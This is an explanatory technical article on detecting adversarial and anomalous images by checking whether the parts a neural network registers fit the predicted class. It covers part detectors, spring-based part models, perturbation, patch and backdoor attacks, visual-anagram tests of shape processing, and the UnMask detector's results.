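# Detecting adversarial and anomalous inputs by checking the configuration of parts inside neural networks

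## What does it mean for an input to break a configuration of parts?

A structural check detects manipulated or unusual inputs to a neural network. It flags an input when the parts or concepts that the network registers do not fit together as they did in normal data. Suppose a classifier, a network that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, labels a photograph "bird" while its internal signals indicate wheels, a saddle and pedals. Either the label is wrong or the photograph is very unusual. Researchers have tested such checks, mostly on images, against deliberate attacks and non-malicious changes in the data.

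A part is a recognizable piece of an object, such as a wheel or a beak. A concept is any property that people can name and that a network's internal activity can signal. Concepts include parts, materials such as wood, and scene elements such as sky.

### From pixels to parts

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer computes its numbers from the previous layer's, usually by taking weighted sums and then applying a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s, a unit applies the same weights at every position and produces a map of activations. These are high wherever the image contains the pattern that the weights match. The final layer turns the activations into one score per class, and the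 class with the highest score is the prediction.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) named units after the concepts they detect. They assembled images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, most of them at the pixel level. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, enlarged the activation map to the size of the image, and kept the region above the threshold. They then divided the overlap between this region and a labeled concept by the total area that the two cover, over the whole data set. A unit that scored above 0.04, a lenient cutoff, counted as a detector for the concept. Colors and textures dominated the early layers, while more detectors for objects and parts emerged in the last convolutional layer. The labels ignored position, so a cat's left front leg was labeled "leg". A method that checks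 the configuration of parts therefore can't determine from a unit's name which leg it has found, although it can still get the leg's location from the activation map.

Single units are an imperfect source of parts, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. As Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe it, a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, that is, a particular mix of units, and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a small second network that takes the activations e and computes a longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, from which it rebuilds the original:

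e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + constant

Each d is a learned direction that ideally stands for a single concept. Chiaburu and colleagues ran their autoencoders separately on each patch of the image, which records where a concept is active. Most vision autoencoders have run on one summary of the whole image, so they don't show where concepts are active.

The evidence only partly supports this hope. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compared autoencoder signals with human annotations of the color, shape and pattern of birds' parts. Even when several signals could together represent one attribute, they matched the annotations much less well than a simple classifier trained on the same activations to predict those annotations. Some known failures of autoencoders directly affect structural checks. An autoencoder can split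 one concept, so that "striped belly" becomes a signal for stripes and another for bellies. It can also merge concepts that usually appear together, and a merged signal for beak and feathers would be useless for detecting a beak without feathers.

There is also no agreed way to tell a good set of concepts from a bad one. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another or with a test in which a language model predicts a signal's activity from a verbal description of the signal. Klotz and colleagues test concepts more directly by editing a picture so that a single attribute changes, then checking whether the matching signals switch on or off. A designer can also avoid the problem by training a separate network on labeled parts, as *UnMask* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020) did to catch a bicycle labeled "bird".

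### Presence, co-occurrence and position

Once a detector has a list of parts, it can test whether the predicted class normally has those parts. A bicycle labeled "bird" fails this test because it has wheels and no beak. The detector can also test co-occurrence, meaning which parts appear together regardless of where they are. Hooked beaks and webbed feet are both common among birds, but few birds have both. Finally, it can test spatial configuration, meaning where the parts lie relative to one another or to the object. A face whose mouth sits above its eyes passes the first two tests because it has the right parts and they normally appear together, so only a test of position can detect the problem.

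One formula covers all of this. Write ŷ for the predicted class, c for the parts that the detector found and L for their positions. The anomaly score of an input x is the negative logarithm of the probability of those parts and positions, given the class:

A(x) = −log p(c, L | ŷ) = −log p(c | ŷ) − log p(L | c, ŷ)

The detector flags an input when A(x) exceeds a threshold τ. With natural logarithms, an event with probability 1 scores 0, and every tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3. The term in c covers the presence and co-occurrence of parts, and the term in L covers their positions. Much of the detector's power comes from conditioning on ŷ, because two wheels and a saddle are likely under "bicycle" and nearly impossible under "bird".

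Simple checks treat the parts as independent and add up −log p for each one, so they can miss rare combinations of common parts. Suppose 20% of the birds in the normal data have hooked beaks, 30% have webbed feet, and 0.1% have both. Assuming independence, a detector would expect 6% to have both and give such a bird a score of 2.8, while the true frequency gives 6.9. With a threshold of 5, the detector flags the bird only if it has learned the joint frequency. Joint frequencies are hard to learn because twenty parts allow more than a million combinations, most of which are missing from any training set. Practical detectors therefore simplify, for instance by modeling only pairs of parts.

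### Springs between parts

The idea of scoring an arrangement is much older than modern neural networks. Fischler and Elschlager introduced pictorial structures in 1973, a model of an object as a set of parts joined by springs. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher (2005), in *Pictorial Structures for Object Recognition*, made the model fast enough for practical use and showed how to learn it from examples. If part i lies at position lᵢ, the energy of the whole arrangement is

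E(L) = Σ mᵢ(lᵢ) + Σ dᵢⱼ(lᵢ, lⱼ)

Here the appearance term mᵢ is high when the image at lᵢ does not look like part i. The spring term dᵢⱼ is high when connected parts i and j are in an unusual position relative to each other. The best match is the arrangement with the lowest energy.

Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher also showed that this energy is a negative log probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an arrangement given an image is proportional to the probability of the image given the arrangement, times the prior probability of the arrangement. They modeled the first factor as a product over parts and the second as a product over connected pairs. Taking the negative logarithm turns these products into the two sums in E. If the displacement between two parts follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the spring cost grows with the square of the deviation from the average displacement.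 Training then amounts to measuring averages and spreads in normal images. They used the energy to find faces and bodies in pictures, but it can also serve as an anomaly score.

In an example with invented figures, a face has three parts: a left eye, a right eye and a mouth. Springs connect the left eye to the other two. In normal images, on average, the right eye is 40 pixels to the right of the left eye, and the mouth is 20 pixels to the right of the left eye and 50 below it. The standard deviation is 5 pixels in each direction, so each spring's penalty is (horizontal deviation² + vertical deviation²) / 50.

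| Input | Appearance cost | Eye–eye spring | Eye–mouth spring | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face | 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| Same face, mouth above the eyes | 3.0 | 0.1 | 188.2 | 191.3 |
| Same face, scarf over the mouth | 1.0 + 1.2 + 9.0 = 11.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 11.3 |

In the ordinary face, the right eye is off by 2 pixels across and 1 down, which gives a spring cost of (4 + 1) / 50 = 0.1. The mouth is off by 1 across and 3 down, which gives 0.2. Moving the mouth to 47 pixels above the left eye puts it 97 pixels from its expected height and raises its spring cost to (1 + 9,409) / 50 = 188.2. With a threshold of 10, the ordinary face passes and the other two raise an alarm.

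The energy of 191.3 depends on the detector locating the mouth first and scoring its position afterwards. Pictorial structures instead choose all positions together to minimize the total energy. If labeling bare skin at the expected spot as the "mouth" adds 9.0, the lowest-energy arrangement puts the mouth there and totals 11.3, the same as with the scarf, so the misplaced mouth is scored as a missing one. Springs can also cause normal faces to be flagged. If the photograph of an otherwise average face is turned upside down, the eye–eye spring adds 128 and the eye–mouth spring adds 232, because this simple model allows for a shift of the whole face but not a rotation.

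Deformable part models developed the scheme further. *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* describes a version in which a coarse template covers the whole object and finer templates cover its parts. Each part has an anchor position relative to the whole, and a quadratic penalty for displacement from that position is subtracted from the score. A high score means a good match, the reverse of the earlier scheme. Training required only boxes around whole objects, and the system inferred the part positions. Each model was a mixture of components, such as one for bicycles seen from the side and another for bicycles seen from the front. A structural check needs something similar, since a single average arrangement would make every front view look broken. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues also adjusted the score of each detected object according to the other objects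 in the picture, which applies co-occurrence to scenes.

### Four ways to disturb the parts

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) defines the attacker's problem for a classifier f and an image x as finding an image x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x), where ε limits the size of the change. The simplest method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one and tends to need a larger change. If an attack makes the model label a bicycle "bird", a human viewer still sees wheels, and a part detector that the attack did not affect will still detect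 them. If the check uses part signals from the attacked network itself, the perturbation may have altered those signals too.

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, such as a printed sticker, designed to make a model err. The attacker changes only one region of the image but can alter the pixels there at will. The patch may cover a real part or produce strong signals for a part where it doesn't belong.

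A backdoor trigger works differently, because the attacker has tampered with the model beforehand so that a certain pattern in the input produces an output of the attacker's choice. In the poisoning version that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes, the attacker adds the pattern to some of the training data and later to inputs given to the trained model. The pattern can be as simple as a small square in the corner of a photograph. The object's parts all stay in place, but an extra signal may stand out, or a label that the visible parts do not support.

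Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, and it can happen without an attacker. Fog, a new camera or an unusual viewpoint can hide or move parts, as the scarf and the inverted photograph did above. A high anomaly score is therefore evidence that an input is unusual for its label, but only indirect evidence that someone tampered with it.

### What the attacker knows

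How well a detector does depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it, but sources define the terms for that knowledge differently. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and black-box when the attacker has little or none, perhaps only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box covers everything in between. Aldahdooh and colleagues use "gray-box" more narrowly, for an attacker who has the training data but not the model's architecture. Freitas and colleagues use it for an attacker who has full access to the classifier but no information about the defense.

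Aldahdooh and colleagues avoid some of the confusion by rating an attacker's knowledge of the detector separately from knowledge of the classifier. An attacker with zero knowledge of the detector attacks only the classifier. One with limited knowledge knows the detector's type and the features it uses, and one with perfect knowledge also knows its architecture, training data and output. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box, but an attack can be white-box with respect to the classifier and still be designed without considering the detector.

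### Measuring a detector

A detector's threshold sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of anomalous inputs that it flags. If four normal images have anomaly scores of 2, 3, 4 and 9, and three attacked images have scores of 5, 8 and 12, a threshold of 7 gives a false positive rate of one in four and a detection rate of two in three. Raising the threshold to 10 removes the false alarm but catches only one attack.

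AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate, summarizes detection across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores above a random normal one, with ties counting half. The example's four normal and three attacked images form 12 pairs. The attacked images scoring 5 and 8 each rank above three normal images, and the one scoring 12 ranks above all four, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector with a good AUC can still perform poorly at the low false positive rates that a working system needs. In the example, a threshold that allows no false alarms misses two of the three attacks.

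A low false positive rate matters more when attacks are rare. If a detector with a 5% false positive rate catches 95% of attacks, then on 100,000 images containing 100 attacks, it catches 95 attacks but also flags 4,995 normal images, so fewer than one in fifty flagged images is an attack.

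## Do image networks learn how parts are arranged?

The misplaced mouth in the face example raised an alarm because a detector first measured its position. A check on a classifier's activations can detect such a mouth only if the activations depend on how the parts are arranged. Activations in the middle layers of a convolutional network do, because moving a part moves the high values in the activation maps. Many of these classifiers then average each map over all positions before computing class scores. The average does not depend on where the high values are, so arrangement affects the prediction only if some earlier unit responded to several parts in the correct arrangement.

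### Recognition without arrangement

Recognizing the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, takes little information about how parts are arranged. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that uses almost none. The network, BagNet, is a variant of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. It scores every class separately for each small square of the image, then averages the scores over the image. The squares are at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side, in images 224 pixels wide. With 33-pixel squares, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring for 87.6% of images. With 17-pixel squares the figure was 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012.

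Five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle. The network often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up.

Some ordinary networks behaved similarly. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with a texture-synthesis method that roughly preserves local features but destroys the overall shape. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognize. The method doesn't work on ResNets, so this result covers one family of networks. In another test, they masked several patches of an image one at a time and then all at once. If a network only adds up local evidence, the effects of masking each patch should sum to the effect of masking them all. This was nearly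 true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks.

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) concluded that networks encode short edges and the relations between neighboring edges, but not how these fit together as a whole. In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder cut silhouettes of objects in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the pieces. According to eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*, these "Frankensteins" confused people but not the networks. A positional check based on such a network's predictions would miss the misarranged parts it was meant to detect.

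### When the task demands arrangement

A network may ignore how parts are arranged because it can't represent the arrangement, or because its training never made this necessary. To separate these explanations, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, scrambled the network's features instead of the image, since cutting up an image also damages the parts and creates artificial edges. They first trained a base network whose units each covered a limited window, between 11 and 227 pixels wide. They then froze it and used its activation maps to train a second network that could combine features from across the whole image. One version of the second network received the maps intact, and another received them with their positions shuffled in the same way for every image.

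Adding the second network to a base network with small windows greatly improved accuracy on sketches, which have no texture, and shuffling removed part of the gain. On a collection of animal photographs and on ImageNet, the gain was small, and shuffling removed all of it. A control network that was just as deep but couldn't combine neighboring positions improved accuracy only slightly, so the extra layers alone do not explain the gain.

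Farahat and colleagues also shuffled the features only at test time, after training the second network on intact maps. Accuracy dropped sharply for sketches and only a little for the animal photographs, with ImageNet in between. Within ImageNet, the effect varied widely by class. With the smallest windows, some classes kept 91% of their F1 score after shuffling and others only 5%. The F1 score combines the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Zebras and brain corals, which have distinctive surfaces, were among the least affected classes, while water towers and electric locomotives were among the most affected. A check based on such a network would therefore probably work better for locomotives than for zebras.

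Convolutional networks can learn spatial relations, but apparently only over limited distances. Even for sketches, enlarging the base network's window beyond 47 × 47 pixels, about 4% of the image, made little difference. Farahat and colleagues found no evidence that the networks captured an object's global shape.

### Visual anagrams

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that uses visual anagrams, which are pairs of images made of the same 16 square patches in different orders. One order might show a wolf and the other an elephant. The test avoids two problems with silhouettes: flipping half of a symmetrical shape doesn't change it, and black outlines can hide small differences. A diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps, produced the pairs. At each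 step, it estimated how to make the image look more like the first animal and how to make the shuffled image look more like the second. It then reversed the shuffle for the second estimate and combined the two. The images imitate paintings in black on a gray background and show nine kinds of animal: bears, bunnies, cats, elephants, frogs, lizards, tigers, turtles and wolves.

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network f recognizes both images:

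CSS = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x₁) = y₁ and f(x₂) = y₂]

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two images of a pair, y₁ and y₂ are the correct animals, N is the number of pairs, and the bracket is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing among nine animals gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that responded only to which patches are present would score 0, because it would give the same answer to both images. A network that recognized each image half the time, independently, would score 25%, so a network can score low and still have some sensitivity to arrangement.

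Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, many of them vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT divides an image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens then pass through a series of blocks. In each block, a step called attention updates every token with information from other tokens, including those for distant patches. The number after the slash in a model's name is the width of its patches in pixels.

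| Model | How it learned | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching images with text | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | From images without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% | 44 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | From labeled images | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 |
| BagNet-33 | From labeled images | 61.28% | 5.5% | 4 |
| BagNet-17 | From labeled images | 55.08% | 1.38% | 1 |
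| BagNet-9 | From labeled images | 41.38% | 2.78% | 2 |

The supervised ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model have the same basic design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP recognized more than three times as many pairs. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether a network uses arrangement. ResNet-50 scored 16.67%, while the best models approached the score of people who saw each image for three quarters of a second. The test had only 72 pairs, but Doshi and colleagues repeated it with 1,440, and the models' scores on the two versions correlated at 0.99.

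The BagNets control for a possible shortcut. Shuffling the patches changes which ones touch, so a network might recognize the animals from the lines and corners where patches meet. BagNet's small windows straddle these seams, so it can use any cues they contain. Its near-chance scores suggest that the seams contain little useful information.

The study also distinguishes sensitivity to arrangement from shape bias, an older and more common measure. Shape bias is measured using images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network scores higher the more often it answers "cat" rather than "elephant". Its score can rise because it has learned more about shape or because it has become less responsive to texture. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 as the training attacks grew stronger, but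 hardly changed its Configural Shape Score. Training on images with altered textures had similar effects. An adversarially trained network with high shape bias might therefore be no more sensitive to arrangement than a network without that training.

Both images in an anagram pair show a valid animal, so a high score means that a network can tell one valid arrangement from another. A structural check must instead detect arrangements that fit no known object. A network could recognize every anagram and still label a wolf with its ear on its leg "wolf", with activations close to those for an ordinary wolf.

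### Where arrangement enters the network

A part's position is easiest to use in layers that still represent the part. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one block at a time to find where transformers combine distant parts. DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. In one condition, each patch could draw information only from patches up to one or two steps away, and in the other, only from patches farther away. The class token, an extra token that gathers information for the label, could always draw on the whole image.

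Removing the distant connections in a middle block changed the class token sharply and lowered the Configural Shape Score, while removing the nearby ones had almost no effect. The distant connections mattered less in early and late blocks, and in every block of the supervised ViT-B/16. Nearby patches may still be necessary, since each test changed attention in only one block. Doshi and colleagues also removed distant connections from all blocks before or after a given point in four sizes of DINOv2, and the middle blocks again had the largest effect.

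The way a transformer encodes position also matters. Attention alone ignores the order of the patches, so designers have to supply position separately. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned code for each absolute position. Two variants, also supervised, use other encodings. One encodes the positions of patches relative to one another and scored 38.89%. The other uses rotary encoding, which makes the attention between two patches depend on the displacement between them, and scored 51.38%. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) state that supervised ViTs fail the anagram test, but the rotary result shows that this claim is too broad.

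The last layers of a strong model retain little information about individual parts, so a check that locates a part, such as the beak, needs an earlier layer. Doshi and colleagues compared the activations for three kinds of image pairs: different animals made from the same patches, different animals made from different patches, and the same animal made from different patches. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, another model trained with text, images with the same patches were the most similar. In the later layers, images of the same animal were the most similar, and by the end, sharing patches made no difference. The final activations of EVA-CLIP thus depend on how the patches are arranged but retain little about the patches themselves. In ResNet-50, images with the same patches were the most similar at every layer.

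*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) examines the middle layers of DINOv2 and a supervised ViT more closely. Its method splits the activation a of the token at position p, for image x, into three terms:

a(p, x) = m + m(p) + c(p, x)

The term m is the average over all images and positions, m(p) is what position p adds on average, and c(p, x) is the remainder, which depends on the image's content. Across 5,000 ImageNet images, the position terms of DINOv2 kept the layout of a flat, two-dimensional grid through all 12 layers. In the supervised ViT, they had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. A simple classifier could recover a token's position from the full activations nearly perfectly in the early layers of both models. Between layers 5 and 8 it did much better with DINOv2, and in the deepest layers its accuracy fell to about 20% for both.

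A detector already has each token's patch position, so it doesn't need to recover it from the activations. The intact grid matters because it allows later blocks to combine a part with its location. Attention in DINOv2 combined the two more than attention in the supervised ViT did. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives a small example, in which a feature for the bottom of the image and a feature for an object combine to form a feature for background at the bottom.

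Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) report in *What DINO saw* that position encodings can bias the features of models such as DINO, so that the features vary with location in the image as well as content. This bias led to poor results when they used the features to divide unfamiliar kinds of images into regions. They reduced it by replacing the encodings with ones based on the distance between patches and retraining the models to reproduce their original outputs. Without such a correction, a positional check might flag a normal part because the object is in an unusual position in the photograph.

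### Part detectors under attack

Even a network that is sensitive to arrangement is useful for a check only if its part signals stay accurate during an attack. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* that these signals often become inaccurate. They made ten adversarial versions of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each targeting one of the ten classes with the lowest predicted probabilities. The attack minimized both the change to the photograph and the combined error of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on the target label. For each unit, they then compared the 1% of normal images that activated it most with the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most.

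One unit in VGG-16 appeared to detect bird heads in normal photographs. On adversarial images, it responded to various objects that were not birds, most of which the attack had caused the network to label as birds. It did not respond to adversarial images that contained birds. In general, the more specific a unit's apparent meaning was on normal images, the more closely its response to adversarial images followed the false label instead of the content. This is a serious problem for a structural check, because a bicycle labeled "bird" could produce a signal for a bird's head, and the parts would then seem to support the label.

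However, the attack moved the activations toward those of the target class without making them typical of it. From normal training images, Dong and colleagues estimated a Gaussian distribution of the last convolutional layer's activations for each class. They then computed how probable a new image's activations were under the distribution for its predicted class. This is the anomaly score A(x) with the whole set of activations in place of named parts and their positions. The AUC was 0.817 for AlexNet, 0.847 for VGG-16 and 0.926 for ResNet-18. These figures don't apply to an adaptive attack, because the attack's goal included only the labels and the size of the change, not how typical the activations were.

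Dong and colleagues also retrained the networks on attacked images, with an added penalty for any difference between the activations for an image and its attacked version. Afterward, the units responded to much the same content in normal and adversarial images. ResNet-18's accuracy on the adversarial images rose from 0.02% to 46.42%, while its accuracy on normal images fell from 66.38% to 64.24%. But these adversarial images came from the attack on the original networks. Under a one-step attack that changed each pixel value by up to 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, the retrained ResNet-18's accuracy was only 3.63%. The units' responses to parts may also change under this attack, but Dong and colleagues didn't measure them.

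Later studies suggest the damage depends on the attack's strength. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) extracts the main concepts from a network's activations before and after an attack. Strong attacks made some concepts disappear and new ones appear. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that still produces the wrong label, replaced the fewest concepts but still altered their relative weights. A check can more easily catch an attack that leaves the concepts in place, because the signals for a fire truck then contradict the label "taxi". *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) describes two small photographs of airplanes that a classifier labeled as birds because of an attack. In both, the attack weakened the response to the concept "airplane".

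Sparse autoencoders have this problem too, because they compute their signals from the attacked network's activations. Separating concepts more cleanly may make a contradiction easier to see, but it can't restore evidence that the attack has removed.

### Which networks could support a positional check?

None of the studies of arrangement built a detector, so we can only infer which networks would suit one. The evidence is strongest for the middle layers of DINOv2. DINOv2 scores well on anagrams, and its middle layers combine information from distant parts and have position signals that preserve the image's layout. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP score even higher on anagrams, and supervised transformers with rotary encoding are also plausible candidates. The standard supervised ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 look weak, at least for a check that uses only their final activations.

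A weak classifier can still supply the parts and their locations to a separate model, such as a spring-based model, that scores the layout. Brendel and Bethge similarly suggest feeding BagNet's local features into a second network that models the relations between them. Other designs represent positions explicitly from the start. Some predict where each part should be, and capsule networks represent each part together with its pose.

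Sensitivity to context could also make misplaced parts harder to find. In DINOv2, the signal for a part changes as information arrives from the rest of the object. *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers* (Saha, Konkle and Alvarez, 2026) notes a similar effect in people, who see the same facial part differently when it is in a different face. A mouth above the eyes might therefore produce a weak "mouth" signal, and a detector would register a missing part instead of a misplaced one.

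Adversarial training made part signals more faithful to the image in Dong and colleagues' experiment, but a different form of it did not make networks more sensitive to arrangement in the anagram study. The anagrams involve no attack, and the 2017 adversarial images contain no deliberately misplaced parts, so a direct test of a positional check would have to combine the two conditions. Researchers would move one part of a familiar object, measure how well the check separates the altered image from intact ones, and repeat the measurement after an adversarial perturbation.

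## Can the parts found in an image expose a false label?

Most published checks compare the parts or concepts in an image with those expected for the predicted class. They don't check whether the parts are in the right places, which is harder. They could therefore catch the bicycle labeled "bird" but would miss the mouth above the eyes. Their reliability also depends on where the part signals come from, because an attack can make a network's own units respond as if the false label were true, as happened with the bird-head unit in VGG-16.

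### A table of parts for each class

UnMask finds parts with a second network that the attack does not target. The first network is an ordinary classifier, such as ResNet-50, and the second is a Mask R-CNN, which locates objects in an image and outlines each one pixel by pixel. Freitas and colleagues trained it to outline parts instead of whole objects, using PASCAL-Part, a dataset with 180,423 outlined parts in 9,323 images. They merged the dataset's finer distinctions, such as 18 kinds of leg, which left 44 kinds of part. A table lists which of these each class has.

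When an image arrives, the classifier predicts a class and the Mask R-CNN produces a set F of the parts it has found. UnMask looks up the set E of parts that the table gives for the predicted class. It then computes the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is the number of parts in both divided by the number in either:

s = |F ∩ E| / |F ∪ E|

UnMask raises an alarm if the distance 1 − s is at least a threshold t. After an alarm, it compares F with the list for every class and replaces the label with the class whose list is most similar.

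Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a bicycle "bird". The Mask R-CNN finds wheels, a saddle and a handlebar, but the table lists parts such as a beak, wings and a tail for "bird". The two sets share no parts, so the similarity is 0 and the distance is 1, which raises an alarm at any threshold. The detected parts best match the list for "bicycle", so UnMask restores the correct label.

A dog labeled "cat" is much harder to catch. The table lists nine parts for a cat: ears, eyes, head, legs, neck, nose, paws, tail and torso. A dog has all of these and a muzzle. If the Mask R-CNN finds all ten parts of the dog, the similarity to "cat" is 9/10, or 0.9, and the distance is 0.1. An ordinary cat whose tail is hidden has eight visible parts, which give a similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89, and a distance of about 0.11. The attacked dog fits the label "cat" slightly better than the real cat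 does, so any threshold that catches the dog also flags the cat.

One problem is that Jaccard similarity counts every part equally, although only the muzzle distinguishes the two animals. The anomaly score A(x) could instead weight each part by how rarely it is found, or missed, in images of the labelled class. If the Mask R-CNN reported a muzzle in 2% of cat photographs and missed the tail in 30%, a muzzle would add 3.9 to the score for "cat" and a missing tail only 1.2. But weighting can't separate classes that have identical parts. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a list of parts at this level of detail would be the same for nearly all of them.

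UnMask's Mask R-CNN locates each part by outlining it, but UnMask compares only the names of the parts, not their positions. A car with a wheel on its roof therefore gets the same score as a normal car. So does a car with five wheels, because the names form a set, which includes each kind of part only once.

### How well UnMask detected attacks

Freitas and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, another convolutional classifier, with two methods that take many small steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes the pixels in a direction that increases the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within a limit. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. They used each method with a limit on either each pixel or the whole image, and at two strengths, for eight attacks in total. They counted any wrong label as a success.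 Half of the test images were successfully attacked photographs from Flickr, and the other half were the originals.

UnMask detected 96.75% of attacks but also flagged 9.66% of normal photographs, which is a serious burden wherever attacks are rare. These figures come from the easiest of four sets of classes, which had three classes, 29 different parts and an overlap of only 6.89%. Overlap appears to mean the share of parts that belong to more than one class. On this set, the AUC with DenseNet-121 was between 0.95 and 0.969 for all eight attacks.

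Some of these false alarms probably came from errors by the Mask R-CNN, because every part that it misses in a normal photograph lowers the similarity to the correct label. Its mean average precision was 0.56, where 1 means that it finds and outlines every part without false detections. Freitas and colleagues consider this score typical of Mask R-CNN on other data.

Detection was better for five classes with 23.53% overlap than for three classes with 50% overlap, so Freitas and colleagues concluded that overlap matters more than the number of classes. Their results for relabeling are less clear. The table shows how often UnMask gave attacked images the right label when MI-FGSM could change each pixel of ResNet-50's input by up to 8 or 16 on a 0-to-255 scale.

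| Classes | Different parts | Overlap | Correct label, limit of 8 | Correct label, limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 6.89% | 82% | 68% |
| 5 | 34 | 23.53% | 79% | 63% |
| 5 | 34 | 29.41% | 73% | 55% |
| 3 | 18 | 50.00% | 77% | 63% |

UnMask did worse with five classes and 29.41% overlap than with three classes and 50% overlap, so the number of classes also seems to matter, at least for relabeling.

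The attacks also affected the Mask R-CNN, although the attacker had optimized them only against the classifier. In the set with the least overlap, UnMask labeled 94% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 68% under the stronger attack in the table. With DenseNet-121, raising the PGD limit from 8 to 16 lowered correct relabeling from 86% to 74%, but the detection AUC barely changed, from 0.95 to 0.958. This is probably because relabeling needs the right parts, whereas detection only needs parts that don't fit the false label. If the Mask R-CNN finds no parts in an image, the similarity to every class is 0, so UnMask always raises an alarm. It would also do so for a normal photograph that is too dark or blurred to show any parts.

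The test conditions were also favorable because each image contained objects of only one class. If a photograph instead showed ten parts of a car and ten different parts of a person, its similarity to either label would be at most 0.5. The bicycle is only an illustration, because the tests included neither bicycles nor motorbikes. Their absence also kept the tests from being affected by an error in preparing the data, which had labeled the handlebars of both "hand".

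Most importantly, the attacker did not know about UnMask. Freitas and colleagues argue that an informed attacker would face a harder problem, having to change both the label and all the parts that contradict it, but they did not test this. The argument is plausible for a bicycle and a bird, but an attacker who wants a dog labeled "cat" would need to change hardly any parts, because the two animals share most of them.

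Freitas and colleagues reply that, in practice, it is enough for the method to work on classes that share few parts. They argue that many applications need to tell a car from a person, not a cat from a dog, and that designers can choose classes with little overlap. This makes sense for a system with a handful of very different classes, but it doesn't help when a system must tell similar classes apart.

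Checks that compare whole objects also assume that a second network will resist an attack on the first. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) checks whether an object detector and a separate segmentation model, which outlines objects, find an object in the same place and give it the same label. In one example, a perturbation designed for the object detector caused many missed and false detections but did not fool the segmentation model. This check needs no table of parts and could in principle catch a dog labeled "cat". It would fail if the attack also caused the same error in the segmentation model.

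### When every class has the same parts

Face recognition is the extreme case of overlap, because each class is a person and all people have eyes, a nose and a mouth. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, therefore checked whether a network's decision depended on these parts. Their detector, AmI, assumes that a perturbed face still has the same eyes and nose, so the false identity must come from something else in the network.

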